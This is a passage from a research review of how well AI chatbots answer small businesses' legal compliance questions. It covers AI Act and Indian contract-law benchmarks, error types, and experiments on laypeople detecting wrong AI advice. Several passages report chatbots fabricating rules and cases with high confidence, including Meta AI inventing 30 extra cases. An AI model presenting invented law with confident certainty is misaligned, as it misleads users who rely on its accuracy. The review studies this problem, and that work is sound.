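| Wrong verdicts | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 (6.7%) | 9 (15.0%) | 19 (31.7%) |

The percentages are shares of all 60 cases, so they combine how often a chatbot is wrong with how often it gives a high confidence score when wrong. Among wrong verdicts alone, ChatGPT gave a high confidence score in 4 of 7, Perplexity in 9 of 14 and Meta AI in all 19. A user who double-checked Meta AI only when its score was below 9 would have caught none of its mistakes.

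The prompt probably inflated these confidence scores. It told each chatbot to act as a senior jurist equal to a judge of India's Supreme Court and to give a definitive verdict, which discourages expressions of doubt. John and colleagues acknowledge this. Ordinary users also don't see a confidence score unless they ask for one. The accuracy figures are less open to this objection, and they suggest that the easiest chatbot to reach can be the least reliable. WhatsApp users can ask Meta AI a legal question without opening another app, and it got almost a third of the cases wrong.

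An owner can't tell much about an answer's accuracy from its tone or by repeating the question. In Virgolin and colleagues' test, the grading model rated the tone professional and clear in 99.2% of cases, including nearly all the answers from the assistant that got 37% of the questions wrong. TESSA's developers asked every question three times, and both assistants gave essentially the same answer each time on 98 of the 100 questions, so an incomplete answer would usually be incomplete again.

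Citations are only slightly more informative. On the AI Act questions, the correlation between a correct answer and correct references was 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An owner who confirms that a reference exists, and even that it is the right article, has learned less than it may seem about whether the answer is correct.

### Kinds of error

Most errors in these tests fall into four kinds: fabrications (invented rules, cases or sources), near misses, omissions and outdated law.

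| Kind | Example from the tests | How well the tests measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A "7-day cure period" that Indian law doesn't contain | Poorly, because an invented extra can slip past a checklist |
| Near miss | Article 49 of the AI Act cited instead of Article 71 | Well for citations, less well for the advice itself |
| Omission | No mention of the duties of a firm that uses a high-risk system | Well, if the question-writer thought of the missing item |
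| Outdated law | An overruled judgment treated as settled | Hardly at all, if the test fixes the law at one date |

Fabrication now seems to be a small part of the problem, at least on the AI Act. The lawyer who marked TESSA's and ChatGPT's answers found unsupported assumptions and overgeneralization, but rarely an invented duty. However, Virgolin and colleagues' criteria could miss fabrication because they list only what an answer must include, so an answer that includes all of it and adds a false claim still passes. Among the eight assistants, those that gave longer answers tended to be less accurate, which may mean the extra text contains errors.

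Consumer chatbots also still fabricate. After the last of the 60 Indian cases, Meta AI went on to invent 30 more, each with a verdict, a made-up authority and a high confidence score. Few users would believe those, but Perplexity's error about the cure period is more worrying. Indian law requires at least 30 days' written notice before a buyer can hire someone else to complete the contract and recover the cost from the seller. Perplexity replaced this with an invented seven-day period that is close to the real rule and sounds like a normal contract term. A search for "cure period" would also turn up plenty of genuine examples from other contexts.

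In the AI Act test, assistants often cited the right article but the wrong paragraph, or an article next to the right one. All eight scored lower when they had to identify the paragraph. A slightly wrong reference may be harmless to an owner if the advice is right. The error is more serious when the advice itself applies a neighbouring rule. One question was about what a provider must do on learning that its high-risk system poses a risk. The provider must investigate and correct the problem, but according to some answers, it had to correct the problem only if the system also failed to comply with the Act.

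Omissions appear to be the most common type of error. Of the ten questions that assistants failed most often in that test, five failures were mainly omissions, three were refusals to give a clear answer and two were misstatements of a duty. One incomplete answer listed safeguards for using sensitive personal data to correct bias but didn't mention that data protection law also applies. Another told a company to suspend a risky system without saying how serious the risk has to be. Both answers read as complete. The answers that TESSA's lawyer marked down were also mostly incomplete.

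The tests probably underestimate how often the tools overlook a relevant law, because every question names the law or makes it obvious. The instructions to the off-the-shelf assistants also began by telling them they were experts on the EU AI Act. The chatbot in the California example answered correctly about one law but overlooked another, and no question in the benchmark tests for that kind of mistake.

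Assistants can also overstate a firm's duties. One question described a new use of an AI system that the company's lawyers had already found not to be high-risk. The company had no duty to keep logs, but the best-scoring assistant said it must keep them for at least six months. Such errors, and answers that said "not necessarily" instead of "no", push firms to comply with rules that don't apply to them. This is expensive for a small firm but unlikely to lead to a fine. In a single accuracy score, these errors count the same as answers that omit a real duty.

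### Questionnaires without AI

An owner who distrusts chatbots can use a free online questionnaire instead, but its reports also have weaknesses. Tao and colleagues collected 48 reports by running six invented cases, including CV-screening software, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, through the eight questionnaires in their study. None of the questionnaires uses AI, so the reports are not evidence about language models.

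Every checker gave a risk level and named some duties. Only four determined the user's role, although the Act imposes different duties on the provider of a system and on a firm that merely uses it, so a user could get the right risk level but the wrong duties. One checker's reports averaged 46 words and another's more than 1,000. The two conversational assistants in the study mentioned detailed duties that the branching questionnaires left out, but their coverage depends on what the user asks.

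The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific writing, though such texts serve a different purpose. Tao and colleagues also looked at 220 sentences containing words like "must" or "should" and found that 168 didn't tell the user how to do anything. This measure is rather harsh, because most of the 168 did state a duty. If stating a duty counts as useful guidance, only about 33 sentences fail.

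The study didn't mark the reports for legal correctness, so it can't show whether a questionnaire is more or less accurate than a chatbot. But it weakens the assumption that a firm without AI would get a dependable answer from a simpler tool. Vague reports may even have an advantage, because a cautious owner who reads that high-risk duties "may apply" might go on to ask someone. An owner in a hurry might instead file the report and consider the matter settled. The researchers inspected the checkers in September 2025, and some have probably improved since.

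### An answer that was right in May

Suppose a 20-person firm in Vienna uses software to sort job applications, a use that counts as high-risk according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. In May 2026, the owner asks an assistant when the rules for such systems start to apply. It answers 2 August 2026, the date in the law at the time. A careful adviser would also have said that an amendment was pending.

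The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July. It came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). If the owner asks again in August and gets the same answer as in May, the date will be 16 months too early.

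In this case the outdated answer mostly wastes money, because the firm prepares too early. An assistant that has picked up news of the delay might make the riskier mistake of telling the owner that the AI Act no longer matters until late 2027. But the amendment didn't suspend duties that already applied, and transparency duties generally still began on 2 August 2026, as *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, points out. A list of eight prohibited practices was complete in May, but since 2 December the amendment has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

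Keeping an assistant current is mostly maintenance. GPT-5.5 with retrieval, which scored 89% on strict correctness, searched a copy of the original Act. If a small vendor had built a product the same way and forgotten to replace the file, its answers about the high-risk deadline would have become wrong on 27 July, while its benchmark score stayed the same. TESSA's developers describe a safeguard in which software collects possible legal updates and a human reviewer approves each one before it is added. They tested the assistant between April and June, so their results don't show how well this process handled the amendment.

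Live web search should reduce errors about recent legal changes, but it doesn't eliminate them. Ten of the 60 Indian cases concerned a 2018 amendment to the law on enforcing contracts and related developments. Perplexity, which searches the web, got six right, Meta AI five and ChatGPT seven. These were the lowest scores in any category. In one case, Meta AI gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 for an answer that relied on a 2022 Supreme Court judgment, which the court had recalled in late 2024. John and colleagues suspect that decades of older judgments outweigh the newer rule in the models' output, which is plausible because more text exists about the old rule. But each category had only ten cases, and all three chatbots also did relatively badly on damages, where no recent amendment was at issue. Part of the drop may reflect harder questions.

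Tests also go out of date. One question in the AI Act benchmark concerns an industrial robot with a built-in AI module, and its expected answer refers to the Act's articles on conformity assessment and on the EU database. The amendment has since moved machinery to a different list, so it is now mainly governed by its own sector's rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Only a few articles of the Act still apply to high-risk systems in products on that list, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, includes neither of those two among them. An assistant that answers this question according to the current law could therefore lose marks. Virgolin and colleagues state that they excluded later amendments, but a buyer who looks only at the score could prefer the assistant that uses the older law.

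### What a score leaves out

Tests without users rely on questions that are already well phrased. One AI Act question, for example, is when a provider may process special categories of personal data under Article 10(5). A small firm's owner is unlikely to know that Article 10(5) exists, and may not know that the firm counts as a provider. Owners who leave out the decisive fact will get worse answers than the tools gave in testing. A good assistant can make up some of the difference by asking where the firm is based or how many people it employs, but most of these tests didn't allow follow-up questions.

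The test also doesn't measure what users do with the answer. An owner may ignore a perfect answer because complying costs too much, or ignore a bad one because it contradicts what the firm's accountant said last year. Two assistants with the same score can also leave their users with very different numbers of undetected errors if people notice one assistant's mistakes but not the other's. Measuring that takes experiments in which people without legal training see the answers and decide whether to rely on them.

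## Experiments on whether non-experts notice wrong legal answers

How often people without legal training notice wrong legal answers depends heavily on the kind of error. In the available experiments, most people rejected advice that had nothing to do with the problem, most followed advice that was nearly right, and few noticed when something was missing. None of these experiments tested business owners on compliance questions. In the closest one, members of the public had to match social media posts to provisions of German criminal law, sometimes with help from an AI that was wrong.

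The task comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and requires users to explain why they think it is illegal. Facebook's reporting form for Germany lists 22 legal provisions, from incitement to hatred to forgery of data, plus "something else". For *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a similar form and tested it on 450 people in Germany recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

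Each participant went through a feed of 12 posts, ten harmless and two illegal. The illegal posts were two versions of the same offence, such as displaying a banned symbol or selling opioids without a prescription. Participants had to pick the provision a post violated, explain their choice and recommend what the platform should do. A third of them worked unaided, and another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale from the AI. The remaining third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with nothing highlighted. In both AI groups, the advice was right on one illegal post and wrong on the other. The researchers planted the errors, so they knew which advice a careful user should have rejected.

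### A single recommendation or balanced arguments

| Share choosing the correct provision | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI gave a single recommendation and it was wrong, 69 of 150 participants still chose the correct provision. The detection rate was therefore at least 46%, and may have been a little higher because some people may have rejected the AI's choice and then picked another wrong provision. This is more than twice the 20% in the worked example, but most participants still chose a wrong provision.

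With balanced arguments, 111 of 150 answered correctly. When the AI was right, the median time per post was 3 minutes 56 seconds with balanced arguments, about half a minute longer than the 3 minutes 24 seconds with a single recommendation. Accuracy in those cases was also 4.7 points lower, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The gain of 28 points was measured with an AI that was wrong half the time. When an assistant is right most of the time, it matters more how often users reject right answers. When the AI had pointed to the correct provision, participants given a single recommendation missed it 13.3% of the time, and those given balanced arguments missed it 18% of the time. The next table puts these rates into the earlier formula for wrong outcomes, on the assumption that people would behave the same way with a tool that errs less often.

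| AI answers that are wrong | Wrong outcomes per 100 if users accept everything | With a single recommendation | With balanced arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 15% | 15 | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| 30% | 30 | 25.5 | 20.4 |

Participants do equally well with either display when the AI is wrong about 14% of the time, which is close to a good assistant's error rate under strict grading. Below an error rate of about 20%, both groups would have done better by always taking the AI's advice, much as the recruiters would have scored higher by following theirs.

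These numbers shouldn't settle the matter. If the 4.7-point loss is only chance, balanced arguments are the better choice at every error rate. Also, an owner who rejects a correct "this rule doesn't apply to you" wastes some money on compliance, but one who accepts a wrong one may break the law. A display that helps owners catch more wrong answers can therefore be worth having even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. For most everyday questions, though, a good tool that gives a single clear answer may serve small firms about as well.

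### Near misses and irrelevant answers

Sekwenz and colleagues planted three types of error. For a post demanding that foreigners be driven out of the country, which violates the provision on incitement to hatred, a near-miss error cited public incitement to crime instead. An overbroad error cited a related but looser category, such as insult or defamation of religions. An out-of-scope error cited an irrelevant rule, such as the one against violating someone's privacy with photographs.

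The accuracy figures below are rough estimates derived from the paper's odds ratios for each type of error. They ignore small differences between cases, and each is based on only 44 to 54 people, but together they match the overall results to within a percentage point.

| Type of error | Correct with a single recommendation | Correct with balanced arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | about 23% | about 76% |
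| Overbroad | about 44% | about 78% |
| Out of scope | about 75% | about 70% |

When people saw a single AI recommendation, about three in four went wrong if it was nearly right, while about three in four got the answer right if it was irrelevant. This makes sense, because anyone can see that a rule about photographs doesn't fit a post without one, but telling incitement to crime from incitement to hatred requires some knowledge of each offence. The California owner from the first example would surely notice an answer about food labelling, but an answer about the federal leave law is on the right subject and looks like what the owner asked for.

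Balanced arguments removed nearly all of this difference. The paper reports that they had an advantage for every type of error, but its odds ratios imply none for out-of-scope errors, which people mostly caught anyway. This is still a good result for a safeguard, because users most need help with near misses.

Some of the near misses may have been debatable, although Sekwenz and colleagues based the cases on real German judgments and two of the researchers, both with experience in law-related work, checked the AI-written versions. One post, for example, urged readers to burn down an office the next day. The researchers classed it as public incitement to crime and treated a threat to commit offences as a near miss, but a layperson could reasonably choose either. In practice, the platform would probably remove the post under either heading, whereas a small error in an employee threshold can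 change the answer to whether a firm has a duty at all.

When the AI's advice was irrelevant, 100% of participants given balanced arguments and 95.5% of those given a single recommendation did not use the option to mark the report as out of scope. This is little evidence of whether people can recognize an irrelevant answer, because the posts really were illegal and most of these participants had chosen the correct provision. The researchers attribute the result to a limitation of the measure or the interface.

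### Whether wrong advice was worse than none

The experiment had an unaided group of 150 people, so it could have shown directly whether wrong advice leaves people worse off than no advice. But the paper and its appendix don't give that group's accuracy, and they compare accuracy only between the two groups with AI help. Accuracy was 46% for people with wrong advice and 86.7% for people with right advice. Without the unaided figure, readers can't tell how much of that gap is harm from wrong advice and how much is benefit from right advice.

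The out-of-scope errors give a rough indication of how accurate people were without help. An irrelevant suggestion provides little useful information, so people who reject it are more or less on their own. Of the participants in that position, 70% to 75% chose correctly. If unaided accuracy was in the same range, a near-miss recommendation cut it by around 50 points, and most of that loss was over-reliance by people who would have been right without the AI.

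On the same assumption, however, the AI would have helped overall as long as it wasn't wrong too often. If unaided accuracy was 72%, a tool that gives a single recommendation would leave people better off if it was wrong less than about 36% of the time, or less than about 23% if all its errors were near misses. Most assistants in the AI Act test were more accurate than that, though the weakest was wrong 37% of the time. The 72% is only a guess. An irrelevant suggestion may have made some people more cautious and confused others, so true unaided accuracy could be well outside this range.

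These results support both sides of the argument about cheap advice. Wrong advice from a tool that gives a single answer probably turned many right answers into wrong ones, but an accurate tool of the same kind would probably still have reduced the total number of mistakes.

### What made balanced arguments work

When the AI was wrong, the researchers tilted the balanced display toward the same wrong provision that the other group saw highlighted, by giving it stronger arguments than the competing provisions. Many of the remaining provisions had only weak arguments or placeholder text.

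The result is more impressive in one respect, because 74% of participants chose correctly even though the display favoured the wrong answer. But the placeholders may have made the task easier by showing which provisions could be ignored, which reduced a long list to a few real candidates. The arguments were also not the only difference between the groups. Only one group saw a provision already selected, and people tend to leave a default alone. Some of the 28-point gain may come from the missing default or the shorter list. A simpler design, such as a tool that lists three possible rules and recommends none, might do nearly as well. The experiment can't rule this out, and it would be cheap to test.

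A bigger limitation for compliance is that the correct provision was always on the list. The balanced display could help people choose it, but the experiment didn't test whether an assistant would find it in the first place. A real assistant can only argue for and against the laws it has found. If it overlooks California's family leave law, it will present both sides of the federal law and still give the owner the wrong answer, which the owner may trust more because the discussion seemed thorough.

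Balanced arguments also didn't improve what people wrote. The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a single recommendation can degrade the quality of users' written reasons compared with unaided reporting. Two trained coders rated the reasons from 1 to 5 on four aspects, including how many of the legal elements they covered. People with a single recommendation scored 0.05 to 0.15 points higher than unaided people on all four, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

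The ratings also didn't reliably fall when the AI was wrong. Participants were more likely to choose the wrong provision, but their explanations looked about as good as before. So if a firm keeps a detailed, well-argued note on file explaining why a rule doesn't apply to it, a manager or auditor who reads the note may assume that the conclusion is right.

Balanced arguments also didn't lead participants to recommend more moderate action by the platform. When the AI's error was overbroad, 91.7% of participants with balanced arguments recommended a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81.5% of those with a single recommendation. The difference may be due to chance, and removal seems a reasonable response to an illegal post. Still, the result suggests that helping people identify the right rule won't necessarily help them decide what to do.

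### Trust in confident wording

Most chatbots give a single, confident-sounding answer, and many people seem willing to act on it. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with 288 people in total in the UK. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts in a Reddit forum for legal advice. Three lawyers and ChatGPT, using the now outdated GPT-4o, each supplied short answers. Participants read nine answers from the lawyers and nine from ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

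People who didn't know who had written the answers rated the AI's answers 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. These differences are small and matter less than the high ratings for both sources. People said they would act on almost everything they read. Another group, which was told the source of each answer, rated the AI's advice 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30. That is no reliable difference, so knowing that advice came from an AI apparently didn't put people off.

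In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the AI's answers from the lawyers' and did only slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so the experiments don't show that people prefer wrong advice. But the published examples show what a reader could miss. In one, the question concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this as the name of a law and suggested a defence. The lawyer suspected that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained what that section prohibits.

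In another example, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised the owner to comply. The lawyer answered that a fence within the height limits doesn't need planning permission unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Participants saw only one answer to each question, so those who read ChatGPT's would have had no reason to suspect that the council might be wrong.

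It isn't clear why people preferred the AI's advice. The lawyers' answers were longer, averaging 170 words against the AI's 124, so a preference for longer answers doesn't seem to explain it. The AI's text was harder to read by a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complicated language for quality, or that they responded to the AI's confident tone. Lawyers tend to hedge, partly because a client can sue them. One of the lawyers called a possible argument "hard" to make and explained when it would fail. The experiments didn't vary length, complexity or tone separately, so these explanations remain guesses.

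If a confident tone increases trust, it will also increase trust in wrong answers, such as the high-confidence errors that John and colleagues found in the Indian contract law test. They demanded a definite verdict in their prompt, but many users do the same.

*The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 study of how a chatbot's warmth affects reliance, looked at ordinary information searches rather than legal questions. Users were much more likely to end up with the correct answer when the chatbot had given it. Trust in chatbots and familiarity with them had little effect on overall accuracy because their effects when the chatbot was right offset their effects when it was wrong. Similar overall accuracy among trusting and sceptical users in a survey could therefore hide a real risk to the trusting ones when the tool is wrong. Users who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong.

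An AI tool can also make people feel that they understand more without measurably improving their understanding. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI reading aid for Chinese court judgments and tested it on 16 people without legal training. Compared with reading a plain PDF, participants finished faster, found the work easier and felt they understood the decision better, but their scores on comprehension questions didn't reliably differ. With only 16 people, the test could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, the clear increase in how well people felt they understood could lead to false assurance.

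John and colleagues also surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had repeatedly come across citations made up by an AI rated how often they check citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. These experiences might have made them more careful, but it may well be that students who check more find more fabrications. Even if bad experiences do teach caution, business owners have fewer chances to learn it, because they seldom find out that an answer was wrong.

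### Errors of omission

Unlike a near miss, an omission leaves nothing on the page for the reader to question. The best evidence on how often people catch omissions comes from a task outside law. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in an AI's analysis of sales data for an invented television company. The participants had no experience in programming or data science, so they read a plain-language account of what the AI had done.

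The researchers took several steps to make participants suspicious of the AI. Each of the eight tasks carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some would be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it. They received $8 for taking part, and the three who did best got another $6.

The participants still missed many problems in the AI's work. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. They were worse at spotting omissions. Although they worked in marketing, most didn't notice that the AI had explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. In another task, nobody named any of the important factors that the AI had left out. Some of their objections were mistaken. One manager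 wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing than for training, which is the reverse of normal practice.

Motivation and knowledge were therefore not enough. These people presumably knew about holiday shopping, but most didn't think of it while reading a seemingly sound technical explanation. The California owner may likewise know that the state has its own employment laws but not think of them while reading a fluent answer about the federal one. The programmers in the earlier coding experiment had a similar problem with requirements that no visible check covered, even though they had the full list in front of them.

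Virk and Liu then tried two remedies on 18 new participants. One broke the AI's explanation into separate steps. The other also showed two alternatives for each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested just one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. On four other tasks, however, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, and these weren't the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. Seeing other options may have made them think harder. This fits the German experiment, but nine people per version is too small a sample to base a product on.

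Professionals have trouble with some of these errors too. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a 2025 interview study, American public defenders described misleading summaries as harder to spot than obvious citation errors. One had received an answer about the insanity defence in Missouri that cited a real case, and discovered only by reading the case that it didn't say what the AI had claimed. A business owner could in principle do the same, but would need to find the judgment, read it and recognize the mismatch.

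None of these experiments tested outdated law, though an old rule probably fools people about as often as a near miss.

### Errors that start with the question

An answer can also go wrong because the user left out the fact that decides the case. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in a small study for *LexPilot*, a test of legal chatbots based on Chinese civil judgments. They hired 16 undergraduates, half of them law students and half with no legal background. Each student read the facts of a case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, in the role of the person bringing the claim. Each student did this for 50 cases.

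In every case, the court's decision had depended on two disputed points, and two legal experts had marked the key fact for each. Students without a legal background included 68.1% of these facts and law students 86.6%, although the lay students' messages were nearly as long. Both facts appeared in 79% of the law students' messages and 56% of the lay students'. The remaining 44% of lay messages therefore lacked something the assistant needed for a definite answer, and a fifth of all lay messages contained neither fact.

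The exact percentages probably don't apply to business owners. The students were recalling strangers' disputes after two minutes of reading, and owners know their own business far better. But the students worked from an account in which a court had already set out the relevant facts, while an owner has to pick them out of everything that has happened at the firm. The gap between the two groups is more informative than either percentage because both groups did the same memory task. With eight students in each group, though, even the gap is only approximate.

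A good adviser would notice the missing information and ask for it. Zhang and colleagues gave the incomplete messages to three chatbots from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5). In only 4.2% to 7.3% of replies, the chatbots told the user outright that the information was insufficient. In another 27% to 35%, they gave general advice that covered the different possibilities, also a reasonable response. In the remaining 60% to 68%, they either predicted the outcome or gave general advice that ignored the missing information.

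In one case, a man had taken a neighbour's sheep after her animals ate his crops. They signed a document to settle the dispute, and she later took 500 bundles of cornstalks from his field. He asked whether he could sue but didn't say what the document provided. It might have given the neighbour a right to the stalks. Kimi K2.5 told him he could "absolutely sue" and wished him luck. This error would have been very hard for him to spot, because the answer was sensible given what he had written. He would have had to realize that the document mattered, and then he would probably have described it.

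*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, a 2026 critique of legal AI tests, argues that people without lawyers are the most likely to ask questions that lead an AI into error and the least able to detect it. LexPilot supports the first claim, at least for omitted facts, and the two weaknesses compound. An experiment with planted errors may overstate how many wrong answers such users catch, because it leaves out errors caused by gaps in their own knowledge.

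This is one of the few problems here that developers can fix without asking anything more of the user. Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models with an explicit instruction to ask for missing details. When required to ask something, the best model, Claude Opus 5, asked a relevant and answerable question within two attempts in 74% of incomplete cases. The models were worse at deciding whether they needed to ask. Asking generally improved their predictions of the court's decision, but across all models the predictions were still about 24% less accurate than with complete information. For compliance, even a fixed set of opening questions about location, number of employees and line of business would prevent some of the worst mistakes, and the owner in California could have answered all three in seconds.

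### Paid participants and owners with money at stake

Participants in the German experiment earned £1.60 for 10 to 15 minutes' work and could earn up to £2 more for correct choices and good explanations. A small firm can lose thousands over a single employment claim, so its owner has far more reason to be careful. Whether being careful helps the owner notice wrong answers depends on why people miss them.

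Higher stakes should help when people could find an error but don't look hard enough. Near misses seem to happen partly for this reason. Participants given balanced arguments were no more expert than the others, yet about three quarters of them avoided the near miss, so many of those who followed a single recommendation could probably have done better with more thought. Higher stakes should help much less with omissions. The marketing professionals were trying to find faults and could earn a bonus, but they still overlooked things they presumably knew. An owner can carefully reread an answer about federal leave without discovering that a state law exists.

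Owners also have options that the experiments mostly took away. They can ask a follow-up question, call a trade association or wait a week. They know their own business, so they will notice if an answer assumes a warehouse they don't have. But study participants know somebody is testing them. Prolific accepts people partly on their record of approved work, and the German study also used attention checks and excluded 39 of its 489 recruits for reporting harmless posts or having technical problems. An owner who asks about family leave between deliveries may read less carefully than a participant who spends over three minutes on a single post.

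The most important difference may be that the participants didn't care whether a post counted as incitement to crime or incitement to hatred, while the owner would much prefer to hear that the firm can refuse the employee's request. People rarely double-check good news, but the owner will probably double-check an answer that imposes an expensive duty. If so, the 46% detection rate overstates how often the owner would notice errors that save money, which are also the ones most likely to lead the firm to break the law, and understates how often the owner would notice errors that cost money.

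## Experiments on who gains most from AI help, novices or experts

People who seldom notice a wrong answer can still gain more from AI help than people who usually notice one, because they make more mistakes without it. Several trials on short, well-defined tasks suggest this. But the "novices" in the legal trials were law students who knew how to read a statute, and most received some instruction in the task or the tool, so their results are an optimistic guide to what the owner of a ten-person firm could expect.

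### Early results with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of this kind, conducted in the summer of 2023. Fifty-nine students and recent graduates of the University of Minnesota Law School watched about two hours of training videos, then completed two tasks with GPT-4 and two without. The investigators graded the work without knowing who wrote it or whether the writer had used AI.

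| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (of 4.0) | Grade with GPT-4 | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | −24.1% |
| House-painting contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | −32.1% |
| Employee handbook page | 3.20 | 3.26 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | 2.92 | 2.85 | −11.8% |

Only the contract showed a statistically significant improvement, about two thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. The time savings were larger, and both slow and fast workers benefited from them.

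Choi and colleagues concluded that weaker students gained most in quality on the two tasks where GPT-4 was most useful, a complaint and a contract. Without GPT-4, a student who had scored one point lower than a classmate on another task scored, on average, 0.66 points lower on the complaint. With GPT-4, that gap was 0.16. On the contract, the gap shrank from 0.56 to 0.19.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers predicted the two groups' complaint grades from different tasks. The students who wrote the complaint unaided had also written the contract unaided, so the researchers predicted one drafting grade from another. The students who used GPT-4 for the complaint had done only the handbook page and the memo unaided. Grades on those two tasks barely predicted each other, so they might have been poor predictors of the complaint grade even without AI. The researchers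 acknowledge assuming that all the tasks predict each other equally well.

The spread of grades, which doesn't depend on that assumption, also narrowed. The standard deviation fell from 0.56 to 0.40 for the contract and from 0.59 to 0.50 for the complaint. With about 30 students in each group, this is only tentative evidence that GPT-4 helped the weakest students most.

The handbook page is the task most like compliance work. Students had to find the statutes themselves and explain employees' rights to take breaks to express breast milk under federal and Minnesota law. GPT-4 saved them about eight of 37 minutes, but it made no reliable difference to their grades and didn't help weak students more than strong ones. The owner in California also faced both a federal and a state rule, and had no legal training. A current assistant would probably do better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so this result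 is better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how well today's tools handle them.

### Better writing without clearly better accuracy

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Vincent AI, a legal research product from vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation to base its answers on legal sources. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan each did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two unaided. The tasks included an email to a client, a contract and an analysis of a complaint. The researchers graded the work on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

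The quality and time ranges below come from LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). The count of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) for students without AI comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain on the four tasks that improved | | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved on five of the six tasks | | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
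| Hallucinations in all the work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

If all 127 students submitted all their work, each column covers 254 pieces, so o1-preview's 11 hallucinations come to about four per 100. vLex advertises that Vincent hallucinated less than the students did without AI, but the difference between three hallucinations and four is too small to mean anything. Retrieval does seem to have kept hallucinations about as rare as in the students' work without AI. Neither company funded the trial, though both gave the participants free access.

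Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism, though the o1-preview model also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. LawNext reports that the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The only clear gain in accuracy came with o1-preview on a task that required students to analyse a single complaint supplied with the assignment. When the answer depends only on a supplied document, the tool can't make a mistake by failing to find a relevant law.

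The lawyer who reviewed TESSA found a similar pattern. If AI help improves clarity more than accuracy, clear writing becomes a less reliable sign of good advice.

Results for one task don't transfer well even to a similar one. In the GPT-4 trial, AI helped most with drafting a contract, but neither of the newer tools improved the quality of the only contract in the later trial, a non-disclosure agreement. Both of those tools are now old. Many current assistants combine reasoning with retrieval, as Schwarcz and colleagues recommended, so buyers seldom have to choose between deeper analysis and fewer fabrications.

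### Whether early help weakens later reasoning

An owner who gets a good answer from an assistant may still have to explain it to an employee or apply it to a new case without the tool. In April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a trial that tested their prediction that early help from AI would make these tasks harder.

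In one experiment, about 100 second- and third-year law students at Minnesota worked through four stages on an obscure topic, restrictions that bind later owners of personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the experiment's paper, describes the stages.

| Stage | Time limit | Who had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the rule from five sources | 75 minutes | One group only |
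| Closed-book multiple-choice quiz | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revision of that memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

The tool was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025. Students who used it for the summary did 50% to 70% better than the others and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also wrote better memos at the third stage, when nobody had AI. The researchers found no sign that early use had harmed comprehension.

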